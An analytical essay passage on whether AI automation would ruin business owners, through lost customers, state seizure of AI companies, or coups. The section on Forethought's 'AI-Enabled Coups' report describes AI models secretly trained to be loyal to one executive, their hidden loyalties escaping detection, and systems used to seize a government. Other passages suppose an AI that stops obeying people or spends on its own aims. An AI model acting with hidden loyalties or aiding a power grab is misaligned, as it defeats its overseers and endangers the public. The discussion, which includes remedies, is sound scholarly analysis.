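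A firm that raises wages gets little of the money back in sales, and a firm that lays people off loses few of its own customers. Owners could therefore ruin their shared market without any single owner having a reason to stop. Henry Ford's workers, for example, were only a small part of his market, since he had about 14,000 of them in 1914 and built more than 200,000 cars. He roughly doubled their pay to $5 a day that year. People often say he did this so that they could afford his cars, but he had a better reason, which was that they kept leaving. In 1913 he had hired more than 50,000 people to keep those 14,000 jobs filled.

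### Makers of necessities and makers of luxuries

Gilles Saint-Paul (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy*, works out which owners would suffer if AI impoverished the middle class. In his model, everyone buys one unit of each good in the same order, starting with the most basic, until their money runs out. A poor household might buy only food and shoes, while a richer one might also buy a dishwasher and foreign holidays.

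Anyone can make any of these goods by a traditional method. Mass production is cheaper per unit, but only one owner has the technology for each good, and that owner must employ a fixed number of skilled staff however much the firm sells. Mass production is therefore profitable only if there are enough buyers. The skilled staff are also customers, and their higher pay creates a market for goods that other workers can't afford.

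AI then replaces all the skilled staff, which cuts each firm's fixed costs almost to zero. Taken alone, this saving would please any owner. But skills no longer earn extra pay, so every worker's pay drops to that of an unskilled worker. The owners are then the only buyers left for the more luxurious goods, and they are too few to support mass production.

Write *l* for an unskilled worker's pay, *cO* for the unit cost of the traditional method, *cN* for the unit cost of mass production and *t* for a tax on profits that funds an equal basic income for everyone. The number of mass-produced goods is

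*l* / (*cO*(1 − *t*) + *cN* *t*).

Suppose a worker earns 1, and a good costs 0.10 to make by traditional methods and 0.05 to mass-produce. Traditional producers would undercut any price above 0.10, so the owners charge 0.10 and make 0.05 on each good. Without a tax, a worker buys 10 goods. If the government taxes profits at one third and gives the revenue to workers, it first collects about 0.17 per worker from the makers of those 10 goods. Each worker spends this on about 1.7 more goods, whose makers also pay tax on their profits. This repeats until each worker has received an extra 0.20 and buys 12 goods in total.

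| Tax on profits | Goods each worker buys | After-tax profit on each good | Total profit per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| One third | 12 | 0.033 | 0.40 |
| 50 percent | 13.3 | 0.025 | 0.33 |
| 100 percent | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The tax rate an owner wants depends on which good she makes. Makers of the first 10 goods sell to everyone even without a tax, so a tax only costs them money. The maker of good 12 sells nothing until the tax reaches one third. At that rate every worker buys from her, so she doesn't want it any higher. The maker of good 15 wants a tax of two thirds.

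Whether owners want AI at all depends on what they earned before it. Suppose 40 percent of workers were skilled and earned 1.5, enough to buy 15 goods, and each firm paid its skilled staff 0.013 per worker in the population. (These figures are invented but satisfy the model's conditions.) Makers of the first 10 goods then each made a profit of about 0.037. Makers of the other five sold only to skilled workers and each made about 0.007. Total profit was 0.40. AI without a tax raises it to 0.50, even though a third of the firms close.

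Saint-Paul considers two ways owners might set policy. In one, a single owner decides. If she makes good 12, she allows AI and taxes profits at one third, which leaves her with 0.033 instead of 0.007. But if tax avoidance kept the government from collecting more than 25 percent of profits, workers could afford only 11.4 goods and she would sell nothing. She would then prefer to block AI and keep skilled workers employed, an arrangement Saint-Paul calls "post-Fordism".

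In the other, owners compete by offering politicians money, and the policy with the highest total profit wins. Makers of necessities gain 0.13 in total from untaxed AI, while makers of luxuries lose only 0.03, so the necessity makers outbid them and the result is AI with no basic income. If public pressure made a tax above one third unavoidable, total profit would be lower with AI than without it. Necessity makers would then pay to block AI, and the maker of good 12 would oppose them. Saint-Paul adds that owners may also value being in business for its own sake. In this example, if staying open were worth more than 0.02 to each owner, the luxury makers would offer enough to get AI blocked.

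Unskilled workers keep their jobs and pay in the model, so it does not describe full automation. It also assumes that AI never lowers prices, since only the existing owners can use it. If competitors could copy them and the price fell to 0.05, a worker earning 1 could buy 20 goods with no tax, and owners would have plenty of customers but no profits. Saint-Paul also leaves owners' spending out of the market for mass-produced goods because there are so few owners. This rules out one of the main ways an economy might replace lost wages.

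### Why each firm automates too much

Saint-Paul's owners try to protect their market through politics. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) conclude in *The AI Layoff Trap* that firms would not hold back from layoffs by themselves even if they foresaw the damage, because a firm keeps all the savings from a layoff but shares the lost sales with its rivals.

Imagine seven identical firms in an industry where a job pays $100 a day and AI can do it for $30, saving $70. A laid-off worker makes up 30 percent of the lost wage through benefits or another job, and spends half of any income on the industry's products. Each layoff therefore costs the industry $35 in sales, of which the firm responsible bears a seventh, or $5. (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas use the same proportions in one of their illustrations.)

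Suppose the daily cost of fitting AI to a job rises evenly from $0 for the easiest job to $100 for the hardest. Each firm automates until this cost reaches $65, which is the $70 it saves per worker minus the $5 it loses in its own sales. It therefore replaces 65 percent of its workers. If all seven firms decided together, they would subtract the full $35 in sales that they lose between them, and would replace only 35 percent.

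In general, if *q* is the spending lost with each layoff, *N* is the number of firms and *k* is the fitting cost of the hardest job, firms automate too much by

*q*(1 − 1/*N*) / *k*.

A monopolist would not automate too much in this way, because it would bear all of the lost demand itself. The excess automation grows with the number of competitors. It also grows if AI produces more than the workers it replaces, because each firm then automates partly to take customers from its rivals, but they cannot all succeed.

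Workers lose the most, with their income per original job falling to about $55 a day, compared with $76 if the firms had automated less. Owners also lose, but only relative to what they could have earned. Profit per job is about $6 a day higher than without AI at 35 percent automation, but less than $2 higher at 65 percent. With a very large number of firms, competition eliminates this gain entirely.

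Owners end up worse off than before AI if the technology is only a little cheaper than people. If AI cost $70 and were easy to install everywhere, each layoff would save the firm $30 but cost the industry $35. A firm that automated alone would gain $25 per job. If all seven firms automated, each would lose $5 per job, but a firm that refused while the other six automated would lose $30. An agreement to hold back would not last, because each firm would earn more by breaking it.

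Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas test six remedies, five of which appear below with their effects in the $30 example.

| Remedy | Jobs each firm automates | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65 percent | A firm bears $5 of the $35 |
| Basic income | 65 percent | People receive it whether or not they lose their jobs, so each layoff still costs the firm $5 in sales |
| Tax on profits | 65 percent | It reduces the gain and the loss from a layoff in the same proportion |
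| Workers receive all profits | 61 percent | They spend only half of the money in the industry |
| Four of the seven firms agree to hold back | 50 percent in those four | They ignore the losses of the other three |
| Tax of $30 on each automated job | 35 percent | With its own $5, a firm now faces the full $35 |

The sixth remedy is retraining, which helps by reducing the income that workers lose. If retrained workers moved into better-paid jobs than they had before, firms would automate too little. But Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point out that displaced workers have usually suffered large and lasting losses.

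Only the automation tax removes the excess completely. A basic income would raise owners' sales and profits here, as it does for Saint-Paul's luxury makers, but it would not change how many people they lay off.

The model has only one industry, and money that leaves it is lost. In a whole economy, the $30 that a firm pays for AI is revenue for the AI company, and owners who don't spend their profits in this industry may spend them in another. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think that modeling a single industry understates the problem, because layoffs elsewhere would also reduce its sales. That is also true, and the overall effect depends on how much of the money saved on wages gets spent. They describe their trap as a vulnerability rather than a crisis already under way, and say it would show up as falling profits during mass layoffs, especially in industries with many small competitors.

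### The Citrini scenario

The best-known version of the argument is fiction. *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence*, which the small investment research firm Citrini Research published on February 22, 2026, is written as an investors' memo from June 2028. It also circulated as "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", and Citrini called it "a scenario, not a prediction". In the story, American unemployment has reached 10.2 percent and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38 percent from its peak.

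In Citrini Research's scenario, owners benefit at first. Firms lay off office workers, and profits and share prices rise. The firms spend the savings on more AI, which allows further layoffs. A product manager who earned $180,000 at a software company ends up driving for Uber for $45,000, and so many others do the same that other drivers' pay falls. Citrini calls the resulting output "ghost GDP" because it appears in the national accounts but never reaches households.

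Some firms lose sales almost automatically when their clients cut staff. ServiceNow charges per user for its software, so when its clients cut 15 percent of their staff, they also cancel 15 percent of their licences. ServiceNow responds by laying off its own staff and buying AI. Falling sales don't slow this down, because AI saves money. A company that spent $100 million on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on employees and $20 million on AI, so its total costs fall by $15 million even though its AI budget quadruples.

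The layoffs reduce spending sharply because they fall on people who spend a lot. Citrini Research estimates that the top tenth of American earners account for more than half of consumer spending, and that losing 2 percent of white-collar jobs would cut non-essential spending by 3 or 4 percent. Workers draw on their savings at first, which hides the damage for two or three quarters. Then software companies default on loans from private funds, some of which are financed by life insurers, and investors start to doubt the $13 trillion mortgage market. The homeowners had excellent credit when they borrowed, but banks had assumed that they would keep earning the same salaries for 30 years.

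On the Monday after publication, the Dow Jones index fell about 800 points. According to Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026), this may have been the first market dip caused in part by "a self-published work of fiction". The economist Paul Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, compared the episode to Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which some listeners took for news. He was cautious about the cause because investors were also worried that week about new tariffs and a possible war with Iran. The fall is evidence of how nervous investors were, but it doesn't show what AI will do to spending.

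Krugman thought the economics was wrong. People who lose from AI will spend less, he argued, but lower prices will leave everyone else with more to spend. Streaming destroyed video rental shops without causing a recession, and he couldn't think of any case in which new technology had caused an economic crisis by disrupting industries. But Korinek and Stiglitz trace the Great Depression to improvements in farming, which would make it such a case if they are right.

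Krugman allowed that AI could cause a recession in one case, if the losers were so deep in debt that they cut their spending by more than the winners increased theirs. He saw no evidence of this, but something similar happens in the second half of Citrini's story, where the trouble spreads through mortgages and company loans. His reply is therefore strongest against the earlier part of the story.

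The trading firm Citadel Securities published a longer rebuttal, *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), two days after the story appeared. Daly recalls in *The Convergence Problem* that the journalist Casey Newton found it remarkable that such a firm felt the need to answer a newsletter post. The rebuttal cites job advertisements for software engineers, which had risen 11 percent in a year, and surveys in which daily use of AI at work was barely growing. If firms did rush to automate, they would bid up the price of computing until people were cheaper for some tasks.

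Citadel Securities also objects to ghost GDP on accounting grounds. It argues that output can't rise unless spending by consumers, investors, governments or foreigners rises too. That is correct, but it doesn't rule out the rest of the story, in which output starts to shrink by early 2027. In a slump, output and spending fall together, so the accounts still balance.

Citadel Securities argues that a slump would last only if firms adopted AI much faster, machines replaced almost all labour, governments did nothing, almost none of the profits went into investment, and computing expanded without limit. Those conditions may be necessary for a slump that never ends, but an ordinary recession requires far less. The 2008 financial crisis pushed American unemployment to 10 percent without machines replacing workers.

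By mid-2026, events had not closely followed the story. In the story, there are about 1.7 unemployed Americans for every job opening by October 2026, while the actual figure in June 2026 was about one.

### Who could spend the money instead

A fall in wages reduces total spending only if other spending doesn't rise enough to make up for it. In Citrini's scenario, the labour share drops from 56 to 46 percent of national income. If workers would have spent nine of those ten points and the owners who now receive them spend five, the shortfall is four points. Citadel Securities puts investment in AI at 2 percent of national income in early 2026, so it would have to triple to make up the shortfall by itself. That would be a very large increase, but much smaller than one might expect from talk of an economy without customers.

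Owners would have to spend a good deal to replace the spending that laid-off workers cut. In the seven-firm example, each layoff removes $35 of workers' spending and saves the firm $70, so owners would need to spend half of that $70 in the same industry to keep its sales up. If the firm saved only $30, even spending all of it would not be enough. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubt that owners spend enough in practice. Rich people save a larger share of their income than poor people, but savings often fund investment, which is also spending.

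British history suggests that investment can replace much of the demand lost when wages stagnate. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes *Engels' pause*, the economist Robert Allen's name for a period of the Industrial Revolution when output per person grew while wages stagnated. By Allen's estimates, output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840 and real wages by only 12 percent. Lichtenberg reports that one analyst thought a similar pause could support the Citrini scenario. Engels' pause does support the scenario's account of workers, but the British economy did not run out of buyers in those sixty years, partly because owners put their profits into new factories and machines.

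Lichtenberg also reports that analysts at the Bank of America Institute found profits rising relative to wages in the United States in early 2026. That is much closer to Engels' pause than to the falling profits that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would expect from their trap.

China is a more recent example. Its households have for years consumed only about 40 percent of national income, compared with nearly 70 percent in the United States, while investment has taken more than 40 percent. The economy still grew quickly for decades, but China also built flats that nobody lives in and factories that depend on customers abroad. If every country cut its wages at once, those factories could not rely on foreign customers.

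AI systems might become customers. *When AIs become consumers* (Rushkoff, 2025), a magazine column, describes a future in which AI agents earn cryptocurrency by working for companies and spend it on energy, memory and processing power. Technology companies would then sell to trillions of machines and could do without human buyers. Rushkoff attributes this vision to technology billionaires and doubts it will happen.

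Citrini Research makes the opposite assumption, that machines spend nothing on consumer goods. Both could be right, because a machine can buy electricity without buying furniture. But if a person owns the AI system, its purchases are business costs, like diesel for a delivery van. They add to final demand only if the system is helping to make something people want or building more capacity for later. An AI system that kept its earnings and spent them on its own aims would be a substitute for a human consumer, but by then owners would have lost control of part of the economy.

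An economy could in principle keep building machines to build more machines. The economist Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky argued more than a century ago that capitalism could keep growing even if only one worker were left to run all the equipment. Rosa Luxemburg thought it absurd to produce forever without anyone consuming the results. She has a point about how owners would behave, since most people invest so that they can eventually spend. But owners can put off spending for decades, and some want factories, rockets or armies more than consumer goods.

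Governments can replace lost spending much faster. American unemployment jumped to nearly 15 percent in April 2020, well above the figure in Citrini's story. But Americans' total disposable income rose that month because the government was sending out cheques and extra unemployment benefits. Large transfers can cause inflation if there is too little to buy, but this is less likely in a country with idle machines and too few customers.

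Central banks can support spending by cutting interest rates and buying bonds. Citrini Research argues that low interest rates won't change the fact that an AI agent can do a product manager's work for $200 a month. The South Korean newspaper Dong-A Ilbo reports that Federal Reserve officials have said monetary policy alone can't cure unemployment caused by AI. These are good reasons to doubt that central banks could get people's old jobs back. But central banks exist to deal with shortages of total spending, although they can be slow. After 2008 the Federal Reserve kept interest rates near zero for seven years, and unemployment did not return to 5 percent until 2015.

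Poorer countries have fewer options. In Citrini's story, AI takes over the work of India's software exporters, who sell more than $200 billion of services a year. The rupee falls 18 percent in four months, and the government begins talks with the International Monetary Fund. India could print rupees to support spending at home, but it couldn't print the dollars it needs for imports. In this scenario, the exporting firms' owners lose their customers, their workers lose their jobs, and most of the gains go to owners in other countries.

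### A recession or a change of customers

The argument is a reasonable case for a recession. Layoffs could come within months, while new factories and laws take years, and households with large mortgages might cut their spending sharply in the meantime. Economies recover from such slumps. American output fell by more than a quarter between 1929 and 1933 but was back at its 1929 level by 1937.

The argument that owners would be ruined permanently is much weaker, because whoever receives the income that workers lose can spend it, invest it or pay it in tax. Firms would have to find out what those people want. A company that sells family cars might close while one that builds data centres or private aircraft expands. This is roughly what happens in Saint-Paul's model, where AI drives the makers of some goods out of business but raises the profits of owners as a group.

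Owners could protect themselves by spreading their wealth across many firms. Saint-Paul gives each good a separate owner, but many real investors hold shares in hundreds of companies. In the example above, the profits of someone with an equal stake in all 15 firms would rise by a quarter when AI arrived, even though five of the firms had closed. The owners most at risk, many of whom are not very rich, are those whose wealth is in one business that sells to ordinary people, such as a restaurant or a regional chain of shops.

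Losing customers would therefore be a disaster for some owners, but it is unlikely to be a catastrophe for owners in general unless governments fail to act and the slump leads to something worse, such as war. Even a full recovery in sales might bring workers little relief, because if firms recovered by selling to richer people, governments or one another, they would not need workers as customers or staff.

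## How owners could lose their property and power

Owners who sold to governments after losing their customers would depend on a buyer that can also change the law. Fernando Borretti argues in *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* that owners would eventually lose everything to the state. He says that once machines do all the work, a government could seize a company without losing any of its output, and would do so in a serious enough war.

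### Why owners would become unnecessary

Borretti pictures the automated economy as a pyramid. AI systems and robots at the base do all the work, and the state at the top has a monopoly on violence. Between them is a very thin layer of shareholders, and he sees no role for them. They couldn't serve as army officers, as aristocrats once did, because machines would plan wars as well as fight them. Some might still be chief executives, though only in name.

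| Premise | Kind of claim | Does it need AI that obeys whoever holds office? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Machines do all mental and physical work at least as well as people and more cheaply, including the work of managers | Economic | No |
| 2. Owners then contribute nothing that production, war or government needs | Economic and political | No |
| 3. Their wealth is a legal claim to profits, which the state enforces and can alter | Political | No |
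| 4. Owners have no army and too little influence over the state to protect that claim | Political | Yes, because AI that obeyed its owners could defend them |
| 5. In a war or emergency, owners get in the way of a state that wants their factories | Political | No |
| 6. Seizing the factories costs no output, because the same machines go on doing the same work | Economic | Yes |
| 7. States that leave decisions to AI then outcompete states that wait for human approval, so officials lose power too | Political | No |

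In Borretti's illustration, a government at war wants to requisition planes and factories, and the owners sue. The government arrests them and transfers their shares. The next day, generals and members of Congress sit on the board of Raytheon, an arms manufacturer, and the AI system that runs the company goes back to building missiles. Borretti compares the machines to bees, which return to work after someone takes their honey.

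Borretti admits that he can't prove machines will be able to do everything, and he expects readers to disagree mainly with his claim that rich people have little political power. His argument that the state would take owners' property requires AI that can run the economy, but it depends just as heavily on that AI obeying the government, even against the wishes of the company that built it. Later in the essay, he doubts that a vastly more intelligent machine would be content to serve people forever. If it weren't, a government that seized an AI company might be unable to control the company's systems either. Owners would still lose, but to the machines rather than the state.

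The last premise is that officials would lose power after the owners do. Borretti argues that because humans sleep and think slowly, a state that waited for its leaders to wake up would lose to one whose AI could organise a counter-attack immediately. He anticipates the objection that democracies have tended to outcompete autocracies, and replies that a democracy of dolphins would still lose to an autocracy of humans. The comparison makes it plausible that a large enough gap in intelligence matters more than the form of government. It doesn't establish that a state has to give up the final decision to benefit from intelligent machines, a question that also arises in the debate over gradual disempowerment. Owners could lose their property even if this last premise is false.

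### When seizing property is cheap

Governments usually have good financial reasons to respect property. Suppose ten AI companies each make a profit of $100 billion a year and pay a quarter of it in tax. If the government seizes one of them and its profit stays the same, the government gains $75 billion a year. It still gains $25 billion if the profit falls by half. But the owners of the other nine may then expect to be next. If they invest less and their profits drop by a third, the government loses $75 billion a year in tax from them, which cancels even the larger gain.

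Rulers also need people to lend them money. England's revolution of 1688 made it much harder for kings to go back on their debts without Parliament's consent. *Constitutions and Commitment* (Douglass North and Barry Weingast, 1989) points out that government debt rose from about £1 million to nearly £17 million within nine years, because lenders now expected to be repaid. The money helped England fight France.

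Borretti answers that these reasons exist only because people create wealth. People work and invest less when they expect the state to take the proceeds, but obedient machines would work just as hard. A state that collected enough revenue from machines might not need to borrow from rich people either. Owners also contribute savings, but a government could reinvest a company's profits itself.

He claims that states have always seized the wealth of rich people who lack power, but he gives no examples. Many such seizures have occurred, and their effects on output differed greatly.

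| Seizure | Who kept the property running | What happened to output |
|---|---|---|
| Henry VIII of England took the lands of about 800 monasteries between 1536 and 1540 | Tenant farmers, who now paid rent to a different landlord | Farming continued |
| Iran nationalised the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company in 1951 | Iranian staff, after the British technicians left and Britain organised a boycott | Oil production fell by more than 95 percent within two years |
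| Idi Amin expelled Uganda's Asian minority in 1972 and gave away their businesses | New owners with little experience, often soldiers | Many of the businesses collapsed |
| Russia arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky in 2003 and broke up his oil company, Yukos | Mostly the same workers, under the state company Rosneft | Oil kept flowing, though national production grew more slowly |

Seizure did little economic harm in England and Russia, where the people who did the work stayed, but a lot in Uganda, where the owners ran the businesses themselves and had to leave. This supports Borretti's argument, because under full automation no owner would do the work. Seizure may even have helped the English economy in the long run. Leander Heldring, James Robinson and Sebastian Vollmer found that parishes where monasteries had owned land later had more agricultural innovation and industry, probably because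 the land came onto the market.

Iran's nationalization of its oil industry in 1951 is a warning to a government that plans to seize an AI company. Iran had the wells and the refinery, but foreigners had much of the expertise and controlled the tankers needed to export the oil. An AI company might similarly keep the only copies of its models abroad, or train them to stop working for anyone who took them by force. Whether a government could seize the company without losing anything would then depend on whom the models obey, which engineers and executives decide years before a seizure.

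AI managers that follow orders would also follow bad ones. Officials who had seized a steel company could tell its AI manager to sell below cost or to buy from their relatives, and the company would be run badly. A private owner who gave such orders would lose business to a competitor. If the state owned every company, there would be no domestic competitor to reveal the losses, although a comparison with a rival country might.

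A government that can easily seize property can also tax it heavily. Oil is again the closest comparison, because an oil field can't move abroad and will produce for whoever operates it. Norway takes 78 percent of oil companies' profits in tax, and the companies keep drilling there, partly because they can deduct their costs. If AI were as immobile as an oil field, owners in a well-run country could expect similarly heavy taxes. At Norway's rate, they would still keep $22 of every $100 in profit, and the government could collect the rest without arresting them.

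Democracies at war have often taken control of companies temporarily without taking the shares. The American government took over dozens of businesses during the Second World War. In 1944 soldiers carried Sewell Avery, the chairman of the retailer Montgomery Ward, out of his office because he refused to leave. The shareholders got their company back the next year. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, but the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do it, and he returned them. Borretti could reply that his argument is about wars that threaten a country's survival, and that the Korean War did not threaten the survival of the United States. But the steel companies, which had no army, won against a wartime president because officials obeyed the court. Machines trained to obey the president rather than the law might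 have kept the mills.

### Compulsory powers against AI companies in 2026

No government had openly seized a leading AI company by December 2026, but the American government threatened or used compulsory powers several times that year. The first major dispute was over Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. An official told reporters Copp and Duncan that if Anthropic refused, Hegseth would invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to work for the Pentagon (*Hegseth threatens to force AI firm to share tech, escalating Anthropic standoff*).

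The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets a president make companies put defence orders first. According to Business Today's *Trump vs Anthropic*, the government has to pay for what it orders, and the law does not typically allow it to seize companies. In AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026), the attorney Joel Dodge says that no government has ever used the act to make a company supply a product the company considers unsafe. But the act's scope has widened. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, complains that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for intervening in the economy.

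Anthropic refused, and that Friday President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. In March the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, which stopped defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. Anthropic says this has cost it billions of dollars, and it sued. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, a federal judge in California struck down one version of the label in August and found that the department had violated the company's right to free speech. But in September an appeals court in Washington upheld another version by two votes to one.

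Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request in November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

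The September ruling is also relevant to Borretti's claim that owners have no power of their own. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. A company whose product can stop an army from functioning has considerable leverage, at least until the army finds another supplier. But the Pentagon used this risk as a reason to exclude Anthropic, so such leverage may also make governments more eager to take control.

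In June the government used a different power, export controls, to order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for every customer. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known American use of export controls against a particular advanced AI model. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the government's concern, but that it understood someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models* quotes the company as saying that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, has since vowed to use export controls and other executive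 powers against AI companies that don't cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*.

Anthropic's investors lost no shares because of this, and by November the company was about to go public. But a government that can shut off a company's best products in one evening can ask for a great deal in return for restoring them.

The government has also become a shareholder in some companies, so far mostly by agreement. In 2025 it paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel and took no seat on the board. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that Trump answered "I might" when *TIME* asked whether he would do the same with the two AI companies. Moon (2026), *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, recounts that Sam Altman had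 already floated having leading AI companies give 5 percent of their shares to American public funds. Prospect's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* describes Senator Bernie Sanders's bill for a 50 percent levy on AI companies, which they would pay in shares. At the $1.4 trillion valuation that OpenAI was seeking in the autumn, 5 percent of the company would be worth $70 billion and 50 percent would be worth $700 billion.

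Kalash, in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that governments are already partly nationalising AI through such stakes, along with subsidies, contracts and export controls. He would accept small public holdings but wants their voting rights limited so that politicians can't use them to control the AI systems. This outcome would be much milder than the one Borretti describes, because the original owners would keep most of their shares and their board seats.

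The same government has let the industry largely regulate itself. When Anthropic, OpenAI and other technology companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House in September, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that the companies have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and want an independent committee to start checking their compliance by January 31, 2027. Anthropic signed the accord four days after losing in the appeals court. The year's news might suggest that owners had plenty of influence as a group, but that any one of them could quickly lose the government's favour.

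### Managers, insiders and coups

Owners could also lose power to the people who run their companies. Most shareholders have always had to trust managers who know far more than they do, and AI managers would make the problem worse. Suppose an AI system makes 500 important decisions a day. If a company's directors spent eight hours a day reviewing them, at ten minutes each, they would get through only 48. They could ask another AI system to check the rest, but they would have to trust that one too. In practice, whoever could change the AI systems' instructions would control the company, and that might be a handful of engineers and executives.

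Governments still seem to think that human managers matter. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia in November 2026, during a scandal, and the board reinstated him on November 23. Tom's Hardware's *US defense officials considered using Cold War law to force Nvidia* relays a *Washington Post* report that defence officials had considered using the Defense Production Act to pressure the board. Trump confirmed that he had called into a board meeting to argue for Huang's return. The report about the act relies on three unnamed people, and Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act* quotes a Pentagon official who said that the conversations never happened. If they did, officials thought one human manager important enough to consider emergency powers, which would be surprising in an economy where executives are ceremonial. They don't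 seem to have worried about owners, since Huang owns less than 4 percent of Nvidia and the directors they considered pressuring represent the owners of the rest.

Insiders with obedient AI might take over more than a company. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a few people could use AI to take over a whole country. Today, people plotting a coup depend on soldiers and officials who could refuse to help, just as rulers facing a revolt do. If machines did those jobs, the plotters would need only machines that obeyed them.

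Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe several ways people could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that answer to one person. An executive at an AI company could secretly train its models to be loyal to him, and the government and the army could adopt them without noticing. Or a small group could keep the most powerful systems to itself and use them to plan, persuade and hack far better than its opponents. The plotters might not need to control the whole army. Some past coups succeeded with a few battalions because the rest of the armed forces did not intervene.

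Such a coup would ruin most owners along with everyone else. For example, a founder might own 2 percent of an AI company whose systems are secretly loyal to him and have taken over the government. Investors own the other 98 percent, but the courts that would enforce their claim now answer to the founder. He could stop paying investors dividends, though he might keep paying so that they stay quiet.

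Borretti assumes that machines obey whoever legally holds office, while the Forethought report assumes that they obey particular people, whether or not those people hold office. The report's main remedies are to train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, search them for secret loyalties, and give several independent groups access to the most capable ones. A system that refused to help with a coup might also protect owners from an illegal seizure, but not from one that a parliament had voted for.

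The political logic is sound up to a point, because many coups have failed when people refused to cooperate. But nobody has carried out a coup of this kind, and it would probably be difficult. An AI's secret loyalty would have to go undetected by people testing for it, and the engineers who put it there would have to keep quiet. Rival companies and foreign governments would also have powerful AI. The plotters would have the best chance if one company or government were far ahead of the rest.

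### Why owners might stay secure

Borretti anticipates the objection that the rich already control the state, and there is some evidence that they have considerable influence over it. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 proposed changes in American policy from 1981 to 2002. They found that the preferences of affluent people and business groups helped to predict which proposals succeeded, while those of average citizens had almost no independent effect. Other researchers have pointed out that rich and middle-income Americans agreed on about 90 percent of the proposals, so one group could seldom prevail over the other. Influence over tax rates may also be of little use in a war for national survival. But owners would have years to prepare for such a war, and could use them to secure constitutional protections, friendly judges and a say in who commands military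 AI.

Ordinary people who own property would side with AI companies' owners to some extent. A government that seized all shares in AI companies would also be taking them from pension funds, and the many American families who own some shares would notice the loss. Politicians could avoid this problem by taking only the founders' holdings or by compensating small investors.

Owners can also keep their wealth in several countries. If every country had a 2 percent chance each year of seizing foreigners' property, an investor with everything in one foreign country would have a 2 percent chance of losing it all in a given year. If she spread it evenly over ten foreign countries that decided independently, her average loss would be the same, but she would have almost no chance of losing everything at once. However, the decisions might not be independent, since a world war could lead many governments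 to seize property together. AI is also hard to spread across countries. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it had counted.

Property in a foreign country is safe only as long as that country's government allows it. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, along with the yachts and villas of rich Russians. Owners who win a legal case abroad don't always get their money. An international tribunal awarded the former owners of the oil company Yukos $50 billion in 2014, and Russia has refused to pay.

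The best protection for owners would be AI that obeys them. Borretti thinks governments will never allow companies to own autonomous weapons, just as they don't allow them to own fighter jets, and that seems right. But a private company that supplied the AI running the power grid, the banks and the army's logistics would be hard to expropriate, because the government would have to be sure that these systems would keep working after it arrested the directors. The company would also be very well placed to carry out the kind of coup that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe, so one owner's security could be a threat to all the others.

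Finally, the people who run the state may be owners themselves. Steve Feinberg, Hegseth's deputy, is a billionaire who co-founded a private equity firm. Rulers with large fortunes have an interest in protecting their own property and may protect their friends' too, but they may take other owners' property when they need money. In November 2017, Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, had hundreds of princes, officials and businessmen detained, many of them in the Ritz-Carlton hotel in Riyadh. They included Prince Alwaleed bin Talal, one of the richest investors in the world. The government described the campaign as a fight against corruption and said it recovered more than $100 billion in settlements. Oil exports continued because none of the detainees was needed to pump the oil.

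### Whether owners face the workers' risk later

Borretti argues that owners risk losing their leverage just as workers do, but later, once machines not only do workers' jobs but also manage, invest and fight. The delay could be long because owners start with money, lawyers and allies in government. Owners could save themselves if they used that time to settle whom the machines obey.

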